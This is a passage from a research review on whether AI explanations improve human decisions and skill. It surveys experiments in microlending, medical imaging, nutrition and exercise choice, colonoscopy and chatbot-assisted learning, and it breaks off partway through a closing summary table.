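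In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, several radiologists said they read the X-ray and formed a preliminary diagnosis before consulting the AI, then went back to the image to compare. One said that if the AI marked the same area, "then we're done", but that a different area would prompt a closer look. Interviews can't establish how consistently radiologists do this when they are busy. But these accounts show how an explanation as simple as a marked region can tell doctors where to look again without giving reasons for a diagnosis.

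Explanations may occasionally reveal a mistake that the person and the model share. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* studied lay people reading radiology reports. On some tasks, readers who were wrong at first moved towards the right answer after seeing the explanation for the AI's answer, which was also wrong. The explanation apparently gave them a reason to doubt their mistake, whereas the prediction alone would only have confirmed it.

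Doctors can also react to a poor explanation by ignoring the advice. Physicians interviewed for *Nothing works without the doctor* (2022) often went back to their own assessment when they could no longer follow the system's rationale. This protects them when the system is wrong, but it can also lead them to reject a correct diagnosis because the explanation was unclear.

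## Whether explanations help lenders and investors change the right decisions

In most of the medical experiments, people who saw a model's reasons still did worse than the model alone. Lending is one of the few cases where they did better. The evidence comes mainly from microlending, which provides small loans, often to people with little credit history. A model predicts whether an applicant will repay, an evaluator decides whether to approve the loan, and the company later finds out which borrowers defaulted.

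### A full file and a reason to reread it

*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. The experiment varied how much information evaluators had about each applicant and whether they saw the model's explanations. Evaluators with both extensive information and explanations achieved a significantly lower default rate than the model alone. Evaluators with only one of the two did not improve on the model's decisions.

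Lu and Zhang think the combination made evaluators rethink their decisions. Noticing a new feature led them to connect it with others they had overlooked, some of which could help correct the model's mistake. Suppose the model rates an applicant as risky because she has moved house three times in two years. An evaluator with a short file can only accept or dismiss that reason, but one with a full file may notice that each move came with a better-paid job. The job history was in the file from the start, but the evaluator had no particular reason to read it alongside the addresses until the model pointed to the moves.

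On this account, the explanation helps by directing the evaluator's attention, even if the evaluator doesn't find it convincing. In *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, Liu (2022) found that loan officers use striking figures in much the same way, as red flags that show where to gather soft information. This is information that is hard to put into numbers, such as how a borrower explains a bad year. Liu argues that people have limited attention but are better than machines at gathering soft information.

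Lu and Zhang also found that rethinking narrowed the gap in how evaluators treated men and women. Lu's research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, describes another microlending study in which evaluators favoured women, partly out of preference and partly because of their beliefs about who repays. Simulations suggested that removing either bias would make lending fairer and more profitable. If the evaluators in Lu and Zhang's experiment had a similar bias, rethinking could have made their decisions both fairer and more accurate.

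A lower default rate doesn't by itself show that decisions improved, because a lender can lower the rate by rejecting all but the safest applicants. Suppose the model approves 800 of 1,000 applicants and 80 of them default, a rate of 10%. If evaluators reject 100 of those 800, including 20 who would have defaulted, the rate falls to 8.6% (60 of 700). But they also reject 80 people who would have repaid, so the lender gains only if a default costs it more than four times what it earns on a good loan. If evaluators instead approve 50 extra applicants who all repay, the rate falls to 9.4% (80 of 850), and both the lender and those applicants benefit.

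Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, looked at both kinds of mistake. Evaluators made a decision alone, saw the algorithm's recommendation, then made a final decision. Some had limited information about the applicants and others had rich information, and only some in each group saw the algorithm's reasons. The final decisions were better than the evaluators' initial decisions or the algorithm's, both at approving people who would repay and at rejecting people who would not. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*) that the collaboration reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals. That is closer to the evaluators who approve 50 more good borrowers than to those who reject 100 more people in the example.

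The two papers may describe the same experiment. Both have Lu and Zhang as authors, concern microloans, and vary the amount of information and the presence of explanations. Lu's research page lists them as separate papers without stating whether they share data. It is safest to treat them as one piece of evidence.

Lu and Zhang found that evaluators added nothing to the model unless they had both extensive information and explanations, whereas Wang and colleagues report that collaboration beat the algorithm more generally, by an amount that depended on the conditions. The difference may come from the measures, since Lu and Zhang emphasise the default rate and Wang and colleagues count correct approvals and rejections.

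The papers agree that explanations were useful when evaluators had plenty of other information. Wang and colleagues found that when information was limited, showing the algorithm's reasons made the collaboration less valuable. This is probably because evaluators with little information have little to check a reason against, so they cannot tell a good one from a bad one. Lay people judging photographs of moles similarly had little to check the reasons against.

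### Overriding a model whose reasons conflict

Lu told ASU News that the algorithm was already highly accurate, so following it was usually sensible. That accuracy also makes it hard to improve on. If an algorithm is right on 900 of 1,000 applications, an evaluator who overrides it at random will, on average, introduce nine mistakes for every one they correct. To break even, they have to override wrong recommendations at nine times the rate of right ones. For example, overriding 45% of the 100 wrong recommendations and 5% of the 900 right ones would correct 45 mistakes and introduce 45.

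An evaluator who overrides 60 of the algorithm's wrong recommendations and 20 of its right ones raises the number of right decisions from 900 to 940. A more sceptical evaluator might override 75 wrong recommendations but also 150 right ones, which would lower the number to 825. Wang and colleagues found that disagreement had a large but nonlinear effect on the value of collaboration, and Lu confirmed in the interview that too much disagreement made decisions worse.

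According to Lu, showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons made their overrides more selective and more effective. Evaluators did not override the algorithm much more often when they saw the reasons. This pattern was mostly absent from the medical experiments.

Algorithm self-contradiction, as Wang and colleagues call it, helped evaluators choose the right moment. Lu describes it as reasons that seem inconsistent with one another or with the case. For instance, an algorithm might recommend rejecting an applicant while listing a long record of repaid loans and a rising income among the features that mattered most. An evaluator can see that something is odd without knowing whether this applicant will repay.

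The form of the explanation probably matters here. Feature attributions can show evidence on both sides, because some inputs raise the prediction and others lower it. Evaluators can only notice a contradiction that the explanation shows, so one-sided written rationales, like those in Xu and colleagues' experiment, give them less chance to notice one.

Contradictory reasons may have helped only as an indirect sign of the algorithm's low confidence. If large contributions for and against repayment nearly cancel out, the predicted risk may be close to the threshold between approval and rejection, where the algorithm is most likely to be wrong. A plain confidence score might then have worked just as well, as it seemed to in Bansal and colleagues' experiments with reviews. The microloan experiment also varied only the information and the disclosure of reasons. It did not assign contradictory reasons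 to applications at random, so the applications that had them may have differed in other ways too.

Wang and colleagues found that differences in how evaluators and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but did not make collaboration more valuable. This goes against the common argument that people should stay involved because they think differently from machines. An evaluator who always gives more weight to age than the algorithm does will often disagree with it, but there is no particular reason to expect the evaluator to be right in those cases.

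### People who avoid the reasons

In the microloan experiment, the researchers decided which evaluators saw the algorithm's reasons, but people who can choose may prefer not to see them. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), online participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender and helped decide the outcome of real $10,000 loans. Each participant considered two unemployed borrowers, one whom an AI had classed as low risk and one whom it had classed as high risk. According to Altiorem's summary of the research, *Preference for explainable AI*, some participants earned a fixed bonus of $0.50 and others earned a $1.00 bonus that depended on repayment.

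Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when offered one. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the prediction, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, according to Altiorem.

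Participants seem to have been avoiding explanations that might involve race and gender in particular. The difference between the two bonus groups was greatest when participants had been told that an explanation might involve these traits. It faded when Chan presented explanations as purely financial, and nearly disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail. In the plan that Chan (2025) registered beforehand, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, this detail was whether a borrower's phone number was odd or even.

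Chan calls this wilful ignorance. A participant who doesn't look at the explanation can follow the AI's recommendation without learning whether it penalised a borrower for being a woman, and so avoids having to choose between a bonus and a clear conscience. Participants who saw that race and gender had raised a borrower's estimated risk were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards treating the two borrowers equally. Altiorem reports this as a 40.6% relative increase, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%.

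These participants reconsidered because they objected to the grounds of the AI's recommendation, not to correct a mistake about who would repay. The recommendation was the most profitable one, and changes in how accurate they thought the AI was did not explain the effect. A researcher who scored decisions only by repayment would conclude that the explanations did harm, but one who cared about equal treatment might conclude that they helped.

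A second experiment, which did not involve fairness, tested whether people recognise when an explanation would help them. An AI had labelled a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They were then told, at no charge, that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate, and again said how much they would pay.

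The news about the certificate should have made the explanation more valuable, as some invented figures show. Suppose the label is equally likely to result from the gap or from some other problem, and that without further information the borrower has a 70% chance of defaulting either way. The best guess is then "default" whatever the explanation reveals, so the explanation doesn't improve the guess. Now suppose someone knows that the gap was harmless, and that the chance of default is only 10% if the gap caused the label. Without an explanation, the chance of default averages 40%, so guessing "repay" is right 60% of the time. With an explanation, that person can guess "repay" when the gap was the cause and be right 90% of the time, and guess "default" when it was not and be right 70% of the time. The explanation therefore raises their average accuracy from 60% to 80%.

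After Chan's participants learned about the certificate, the amount they were willing to pay fell by 25.6% when it should have risen, perhaps because they thought they already had the information they needed. It rose by 23.7% only when the researcher explained the logic of combining the two.

In the employment gap example, an explanation can help a loan officer who knows something the model doesn't find out whether it bears on the model's prediction. The general theory allows for this use, but few experiments isolate it. The certificate is a reason to override the model if it penalised the gap, but changes little if the prediction was based on missed payments. The officer can't distinguish these cases from a risk score or a confidence score. Chan's results suggest that people will often fail to ask for the explanation they need to do so, so if a lender makes explanations optional, its officers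 may rarely open them.

### Which reasons people take up

When people do look at an explanation, it can change what they pay attention to. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2021) tested this with 607 people who played an investment game. An investor starts with 10 units of money and can keep them or invest them with a borrower. An investor who invests ends with 20 units if the borrower repays and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were people who had decided in an earlier study whether they would repay.

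Participants saw ten facts about each borrower, including gender, patience, competitiveness and whether they had older siblings. They made ten decisions alone, then twenty with an AI that predicted whether the borrower would repay, and then decided alone again about the first ten borrowers. About half also saw LIME explanations as coloured bars, which showed how strongly each fact counted for or against repayment. The AI was right about 70% of the time. Participants received no feedback on any decision, so they could not learn from the results which facts were useful.

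The bars changed how much weight people gave to the facts, largely in line with what the bars showed. The bars showed competitiveness as the strongest influence, followed by patience and gender, with competitive people less likely to repay. People who saw the bars relied more on all three than people who saw only predictions, and less on agreeableness, which the bars showed as relatively unimportant. They were also about 5 percentage points less likely to follow a prediction that a borrower would repay.

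That drop is evidence against the simplest view of persuasion, that reasons just make people agree more often. But the explanations did persuade participants that the facts the AI relied on were the ones that mattered. Someone might reject an individual prediction and still learn from the model to see competitive, impatient men in general as bad risks.

Bauer and colleagues tested whether participants' beliefs had changed by comparing the decisions they made before and after using the AI. The explanations shifted beliefs unevenly, which the researchers interpret as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits one's existing beliefs and discount information that conflicts with them. The shift also depended on how accurate people thought the AI was.

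If this interpretation is right, people learn least from explanations where they are most mistaken. The same bars would make an investor who already thought competitive people untrustworthy surer of it, but would do little to correct one who wrongly thought them reliable. Some of this unevenness could be reasonable, because when an AI contradicts a well-founded belief, that is evidence against the AI as well as the belief, particularly when the AI is wrong three times in ten. But these participants had no results to check their beliefs against, and many of them were probably guessing.

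Loan officers can be selective about recommendations too. In an experiment by Jung, at the University of Illinois, officers who had help from generative AI were more likely to follow its suggestions to approve low-quality loans when the applicant had a male name. The officers' bias favoured men, so they seem to have accepted advice most readily when it suited that bias. When officers worked without the AI, paying them for performance made them screen applicants more carefully and eliminated the bias. By contrast, performance pay made Chan's participants avoid explanations that might trouble them.

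The experiments also found that explanations affect bias in different ways. In Bauer and colleagues' investment game, people who saw that the AI treated being male as a negative began to do so more themselves. Chan's participants tended to reject a recommendation when they saw that race and gender had influenced it, and Lu and Zhang's evaluators treated men and women more equally after seeing explanations together with a full file. The setting may explain some of the difference, because gender was one of ten coloured bars in the investment game and participants had their own money at stake, whereas Chan's experiment made discrimination against a real borrower hard to miss. A lender therefore can't assume that its staff will correct for a model's use of gender once they see it.

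Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked for effects that cancel each other out. Their 200 participants classified prices with help from an AI, and some also saw which features had influenced each recommendation. The researchers tracked how often people switched from a correct judgement to the AI's wrong one, and from a wrong judgement to the AI's correct one.

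People who saw explanations found the AI more transparent, and this perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer switches to wrong answers. But it was also associated with greater trust in the AI's competence and a stronger sense that the AI was responsible for the decision, both of which were linked to more switches to wrong answers. The researchers found no comparable effects on switches to right answers, so they see little sign that transparency helped people correct their mistakes.

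An explanation might help a person examine an answer while making them feel less need to, which could explain why many experiments find that explanations make little difference on average. The evidence for the separate steps is weaker than the evidence for an overall effect would be, because Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations but not transparency, trust or responsibility, which they only measured. Naturally trusting people may both rate an AI as competent and follow its mistakes, whatever explanation they read.

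If responsibility does matter, a lender could try to keep it with the evaluator. Lu's research page summarises a microlending field experiment, still under review, in which evaluators were reminded that they had the main authority over the decision. They processed information more deeply and were more discerning about the AI's recommendations. The summary reports no loss in decision quality, but does not report an improvement. In another experiment on the same page, evaluators who were prompted to consider the borrower's perspective and circumstances deliberated more carefully and made more accurate decisions. Both results fit the view that people benefit more from a model when something makes them think through its advice.

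### Why lending suits the claim

Researchers can check a lending decision against whether the borrower repaid, so they can count how often an override was right. The benchmark in the field experiment on early-stage innovations, by contrast, depended on expert opinion.

The standard has a gap, however, because a lender normally learns only whether the people it lends to repay. If an officer rejects someone who would have repaid, there is no repayment to record. Counting wrongful rejections also requires outcomes for rejected applicants, which a lender could get by lending to some of them anyway. Outcomes also arrive too late to help with the decision. When deciding, an officer can check a model's reasons only against the applicant's file.

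Loan officers' own information may be the more important advantage. Costello, Down and Mehta ran a randomised field experiment in which some lenders could adjust a machine-generated credit score, and this discretion helped. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2026) studies a Chinese small-business lender that left decisions to its AI alone from 2021 until mid-2023, then let loan officers change the AI's recommendations. According to slides for the study, one reason for the change was to reach more clients for whom soft information might matter. The study values officers' decisions using loans approved in 2024, so it can reveal little about good borrowers whom officers turned away.

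Neither of these studies tests explanations. Costello and colleagues found that discretion was beneficial, which suggests that lenders can know something useful that a model doesn't. Explanations can help only if lenders have such knowledge, but the finding doesn't prove that they do help. An officer who learns that a business lost money because its owner was ill could adjust a risk score without any reasons from the model. An explanation would show whether the loss had much effect on the score, which would help the officer decide how large the adjustment should be.

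This advantage could also shrink if many applicants use language models, because an explanation that prompts a loan officer to reread a file helps little when the files are too similar to tell applicants apart. Lu's research page describes an experiment in which 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications, while researchers varied the share of applicants who had used a language model from none to 75%. When 15% to 30% had used one, evaluators approved more qualified borrowers without any change in defaults. At 60% to 75%, the applications sounded so alike that they revealed less about the applicants. Evaluators made less effort, became more reluctant to approve loans, and made worse decisions overall.

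The features in a loan model also tend to have names that loan officers understand, such as income or missed payments. An officer who sees "age" in a list of reasons can object to it immediately, which the clinicians looking at heat maps could not do.

These advantages are not sufficient, because the counsellors in the employment service experiment had all of them. Their model's features had plain names, they could draw on what they knew about the jobseekers, and the researchers could later see who had found work. Explanations still made their assessments less accurate when college education appeared among the reasons. In both experiments a named feature probably caught people's attention. The microloan evaluators apparently connected it with other facts in the file, while the counsellors seem to have focused on it because it contradicted what they believed. The experiments differ in too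 many ways to show why their results differed, but an explanation seems more likely to help when it leads people to further evidence about the case than when it only leads them to dispute a general rule.

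## Whether people keep any skill once the model is gone

The microloan evaluators always had the algorithm when they made their final decisions. They may have reread an applicant's file only because they saw a list of reasons, and could have returned to their old habits once it was gone. Few experiments on explanations take the model away and then test people on new cases. Their results conflict on whether people learn anything from a reason given together with the answer.

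### Learning about food from explanations

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Every participant answered three questions on each of eight facts. The first was a pre-test of whether they already knew the fact, the second came with some form of help, and the third was a post-test without help. The 24 questions appeared in random order, so the three about avocados did not come one after another.

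Each participant received three forms of help, each on different facts. With minimal feedback, they answered alone and then learned only whether they were right. With explanation feedback, they also read a one-sentence explanation after answering. The third form came from a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant, which helped before or during the decision and never told people whether their answer was right.

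Raw gains are hard to compare, because someone who starts at 90% can gain only 10 points. Gajos and Mamykina therefore used normalised change, which divides each gain by the largest gain possible and each loss by the largest loss possible:

- if the post-test score is higher, (post-test − pre-test) / (1 − pre-test);
- if the post-test score is lower, (post-test − pre-test) / pre-test;
- if the two are equal, zero.

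Someone who rises from 50% to 75% scores 0.5, and so does someone who rises from 80% to 90%. But a score above zero does not prove learning. Each form of help covered only two or three facts per person, and with two questions, going from one right answer to two scores 1, while going from two to one scores only −0.5. Someone who learned nothing and always had a 70% chance of being right would average about 0.08. Scores therefore need to be compared with the score for minimal feedback rather than with zero.

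The researchers ran three experiments that differed only in what the Meal Assistant provided. The table gives the average normalised change from pre-test to post-test.

| What the Meal Assistant provided | Participants | Meal Assistant | Minimal feedback | Explanation feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Both, after the person's own first answer | 268 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
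| Explanation without a recommendation | 221 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

In the first experiment, people chose better while they had the recommendation and explanation, but learned no more than they did from minimal feedback. People learned significantly more from the same explanations when they received them as feedback, so the content of the explanations was not the problem.

In the second experiment, people committed to an answer before they saw the Meal Assistant's. Gajos and Mamykina expected this to make them think harder about the explanation. People's final answers were better than their first ones, but again they learned no more than with minimal feedback. The researchers suggest that people may have simply accepted or rejected the recommended answer.

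In the third experiment, people saw only the explanation. Someone who reads that avocados are a significant source of fat still has to find the avocado and work out what it means for the choice, the kind of constructive activity that should help people learn, according to the ICAP framework. People made better choices while they had the explanation, and this time they also learned more than with minimal feedback (p = 0.0007). A replication with new participants gave the same pattern.

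People were not randomly assigned to the first or third experiment. Most people in the first were volunteers from a website where visitors take tests to see their own results, and most in the third were paid online workers. But the replication used only volunteers, so a difference between the two groups is unlikely to explain the result. A more serious worry is that green arrows on the screen pointed to the explanation in the third experiment, but to the recommended answer in the other two. People in the third may have learned more partly because they noticed the explanation.

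The Meal Assistant was also always right, which makes the failure to learn in the first two experiments more striking but leaves open what people would learn from explanations of wrong answers. The post-test came within minutes, since the paid participants in the first experiment typically finished the whole study in six minutes. The benefit was also uneven, as people with a high need for cognition (those who enjoy effortful thinking) scored 0.388 with the explanation alone, compared with 0.255 for the rest (p = 0.02). There was no such gap with ordinary feedback.

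### Comparing the answer with the one people would choose

The explanations about food were already weakly contrastive, because with two meals a reason for one is a reason against the other. People still did not learn from them when the recommendation was also shown. When there are many options, a contrastive explanation needs a well-chosen alternative to compare with the recommended one. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* tests whether choosing that alternative well helps.

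In this experiment, 628 people chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62, does little exercise, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. She likes group and indoor activities. The AI recommends pilates, but many people would choose resistance training.

To predict that alternative, the researchers built two models that score an exercise by how well its intensity, benefits and setting suit the character. One model weights these features based on an exercise expert's rankings, and the other based on the choices of online workers who had no help. The expert-based model provides the recommendation when the simulated AI is right. The worker-based model provides the foil, the exercise it scores highest other than the recommended one.

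The system then compares the two exercises feature by feature:

difference = expert's weight × (match of the recommended exercise − match of the foil)

A positive difference favours the recommendation, a negative one favours the foil, and the explanation leaves out any feature where the difference is zero. GPT-4 turned the result into sentences. For Natalie, the explanation focused on flexibility. The unilateral explanation for the same case covered intensity, goals and preferences, and did not mention resistance training.

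Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with one of five kinds of support, then five more alone. The table shows their scores on the last five, adjusted for their scores on the first five, and how often they followed the AI when it was wrong.

| Support | Post-test score | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.32 | – |
| Unilateral explanation | 0.39 | 58% |
| Contrastive, random foil | 0.41 | 54% |
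| Contrastive, person's own first answer as foil | 0.43 | 59% |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 0.47 | 58% |

People who saw contrastive explanations with the predicted foil learned more than those who saw unilateral ones (p = 0.02), even though both groups saw a recommendation. The difference amounts to 0.4 of a question on a five-question test.

It is less clear that the benefit came from predicting people's mistakes. The predicted foil did better than a random one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). A person's own answer should be the best foil, yet people who gave one did not learn significantly more than those given unilateral explanations. They did see fewer contrasts, because anyone who had already chosen the AI's exercise got a unilateral explanation. Another reading is that comparing any two reasonable options teaches people something, since even a randomly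 chosen exercise usually met at least some of the character's needs.

Unilateral explanations, the ordinary kind, may have taught people almost nothing or a fair amount. Their estimated advantage over no AI was 0.30 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.57 before correction for multiple comparisons. The advantage was not significant after that correction, but this does not show that it was zero.

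One of the study's exclusion rules also favors the AI groups in every comparison with the group that had no AI. The researchers removed people who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise, but only from the groups with AI support. People without AI were right only about 31% of the time, so the same rule would probably have removed some of the weakest of them and raised that group's average. The rule does not bias the comparison between contrastive and unilateral explanations, because it applied to both groups.

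Learning more about exercise did not make people better at rejecting wrong recommendations. When the AI was wrong, the contrastive explanation compared its answer with an even worse alternative, which made the wrong answer look good. A contrast chosen to support the model's answer can teach people the task without reducing their over-reliance on the model.

People who were more open to opposing views learned more from the predicted foils, scoring 0.52 on the post-test compared with 0.42 for less open people. Need for cognition made no significant difference here. How competent people felt was unrelated to how much they improved.

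### Support that adapts to the person

If different people learn from different kinds of help, a system could try to choose the right kind for each question. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built one for the exercise task. They first gave 142 people one of four options at random on each question: no help, a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, or help on request. An algorithm used the results to estimate which option worked best, given the person's need for cognition, what they seemed to know, and how certain the AI was. The researchers trained one policy to maximise correct decisions and another to maximise scores on later questions without help.

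In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the accuracy policy led to better decisions than giving everyone a recommendation and an explanation each time. Some groups outperformed the AI. In the second experiment, people with a low need for cognition were right 77% of the time with this policy, compared with 73% for the AI alone.

The learning policy was much less successful. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more with it than with the accuracy policy, but no more than with an ordinary recommendation and explanation. In the second, it had no significant advantage over any other kind of support for either group.

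The second experiment also retested the most encouraging result from the nutrition study, this time with an AI that was wrong on four of the 15 questions. Among people with a low need for cognition, those who saw only explanations learned more than those who also saw recommendations (p = 0.04). People with a high need for cognition did not learn more from explanations alone, although they had gained the most from the same design in the nutrition study. When Buçinca and colleagues compared all six kinds of support and corrected for multiple tests, they found no significant differences in learning. The retest therefore only weakly supports the nutrition result.

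The people who learned more from explanations alone also followed the AI's mistakes more often (p = 0.04). An explanation of a wrong answer still points towards that answer, and a conclusion people reach themselves may feel more like their own. In the first experiment, over-reliance on the AI was almost uncorrelated with learning (r = 0.008). This fits poorly with the argument from effort, which implies that people who think harder about explanations will both learn more and catch more errors.

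A revised manuscript, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), suggests that the learning policy had too few techniques to choose from. The researchers knew of only one technique shown to help people learn, giving an explanation without a recommendation, and only one study had validated it. So far, adaptive support has reliably improved only people's accuracy while the AI is present, although Harvard SEAS presents it as an answer to the loss of expertise.

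### Radiologists and medical novices

Doctors have more at stake than online workers choosing exercises for invented characters, who have little reason to remember what they read. Doctors also know more about what they are looking at. In *Promoting Learning Through Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Ellenrieder, Kallina and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists to outline brain tumours on a total of 690 scans with help from a machine-learning system. Some radiologists had a system that performed well and others had one that performed poorly, and only some in each group saw explanations of the system's output.

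TU Darmstadt's *Evaluating Brain Tumours with Artificial Intelligence* reports that radiologists learned more when an AI system's advice came with explanations. Those who used a poor system without explanations got worse. Explanations prevented this, and some radiologists even learned from the poor system's errors. The researchers varied the explanations separately from the quality of the advice, so this is more direct evidence that explanations help people learn than a comparison with people who had no help.

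This also fits the theory that people judge explanations by what they already know. A radiologist can compare a marked outline with the scan and see where it is wrong, but someone who knows little about exercise may not notice that a reason for pilates is bad. However, the study's 690 scans are weaker evidence about radiologists in general than results from 690 people would be, because scans marked by the same radiologist are not independent.

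*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested beginners on a larger scale. In two experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital, 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. In the first, the researchers randomly assigned each person to have an AI's help during training, during the diagnostic task that followed, both or neither. Novices who had trained with the AI were more accurate on the later task even when they did it alone.

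In the second experiment, novices began the task with or without an AI's help and then continued without it. The help was the AI's estimate of the chance of cancer, either alone or with highlights of the scan features related to that estimate. Early help improved novices' later performance without it, but that improvement alone does not show whether they learned from the highlights or from the estimates.

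These novices saw an answer and a reason together and still learned, unlike the people who used the Meal Assistant. The difference may be due to the task. A sentence about avocados adds little once someone knows which meal to choose, but a highlighted spot on a scan shows a beginner where to look, and they will need to search the next scan in the same way. The novices also wanted to learn, while most people in the nutrition study were there to take a quiz. He et al. compare the process to learning from someone else's experience. Beginners learn little from their own early practice because they do not know which features matter, and the AI gives them examples that show both the features and the diagnosis.

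However, doctors who learn from the same model could pick up the same mistakes, which would make second opinions less useful. Suppose three readers are each right 80% of the time and decide by majority vote. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time, but if they all make the same errors, it is right only 80% of the time. In the first experiment, AI help during training led to more shared errors than AI help during the task. In the second, earlier help reduced shared errors once the AI was gone. A hospital that wants second opinions would need to know which effect to expect, and two experiments with different designs are not enough to tell.

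### Whether experienced doctors lose skill

The best-known evidence that AI can erode experts' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection marks suspicious spots on the screen without giving reasons, so the studies test what happens when doctors get used to a model's help, but not whether explanations would change it.

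The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of lost skill after exposure to AI, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. It covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of those performed in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those performed in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

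A fall of that size matters to patients, but nobody randomly assigned the endoscopists to use AI. The season, the mix of patients or some other change could have contributed. For example, if doctors reserved the AI for the patients they were most worried about, they would find fewer adenomas in the other patients even if their skill hadn't changed.

A Norwegian trial suggests the opposite. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the six experienced endoscopists, this share hardly changed across the three phases, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Among the seven less experienced ones, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5%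 with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it.

That last figure mostly reflects which endoscopists did the work, rather than a partly lasting gain. Three of the seven endoscopists performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, and all three had found relatively few polyps from the start. If every endoscopist had repeated their rate from the first phase, the group would still have reached 35.8%. The researchers also found no significant change when they allowed for differences between endoscopists.

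The two studies may be more compatible than they seem. For experienced endoscopists, the odds of a detection fell to an estimated 0.69 of their earlier level in the Polish study (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89) and 0.93 in the Norwegian one (0.76 to 1.12). A modest loss would fit both results. The studies also counted different growths, and the Polish doctors still worked at centres that routinely used AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it.

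Beginners might benefit from AI where experts do not. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that endoscopists who trained with AI performed better on quality measures in their later independent work than those who trained conventionally. The study used existing records and compared only six endoscopists, so differences between individuals could easily explain the result.

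### Practice with language models

*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which Bastani and colleagues let some high-school students practise mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot. On a later exam without it, these students scored lower than those who had practised without a chatbot. Students whose chatbot gave hints but withheld answers largely avoided this loss. That does not show that they gained skill from the chatbot. They may have done better than the unrestricted group because they had no chatbot answers to copy, or because they had to do more of the work themselves.

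*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a similar effect after much briefer use. In its second experiment, people solved fraction problems with or without AI and then continued alone. Those who had used AI solved 71% of the last three problems, while the others solved 77%. The AI group also skipped more problems, although that difference was not significant overall. According to He and colleagues, the losses in this research fell mainly on people who had asked the AI for direct solutions. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for solutions may have been less able or less motivated to begin with.

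*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had never asked. The researchers randomly varied the cost of asking to make the comparison fair, but this had only a weak effect on how often people asked. The gap could therefore mean that help reduced learning or that people who found the puzzles harder asked for more help.

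Working professionals have not clearly done better. *Verification Learning Theory* also describes a preregistered experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which management consultants did data-science tasks better with GPT-4. When they later answered questions without it, they knew no more than consultants who had used ordinary online resources. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) summarises an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who learned an unfamiliar library with AI did worse on a later quiz than those who learned it without AI.

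Some results are positive. *AI to Learn 2.0* also cites a study in which physics students with an AI tutor designed for particular lessons scored higher on an immediate test than students in an active-learning class. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that some of the benefit of AI carried over to a follow-up exercise without it, mainly for people with less education. It found no harm to anyone. The researchers avoid calling this learning because the exercise came immediately afterwards and did not require the same skills.

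*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a study in which people used AI help repeatedly over several weeks. Their judgements improved while they had the help, but their accuracy before receiving it in each session did not detectably rise from one session to the next. Their accuracy on new items just after using the AI declined over the weeks.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of explanations, because most compare chatbot users with people who had no AI, and the chatbots mixed answers, reasons, hints and corrections. They do show that having explanations available is not enough for lasting skill. The students with the unrestricted chatbot could have asked it to explain every step, but they could also ask for the answer.

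### The conditions under which skill lasted

Four conditions went with better performance after the model was gone, or at least with less harm. The evidence for each is thin.

| Condition | Best evidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| People get a reason but no answer | Gajos and Mamykina's third experiment and its replication | The AI was always right, and a retest with an AI that made mistakes gave mixed results |
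| The reason compares the answer with a plausible alternative | The exercise experiment with 628 people | One experiment, with a gain of less than half a question |
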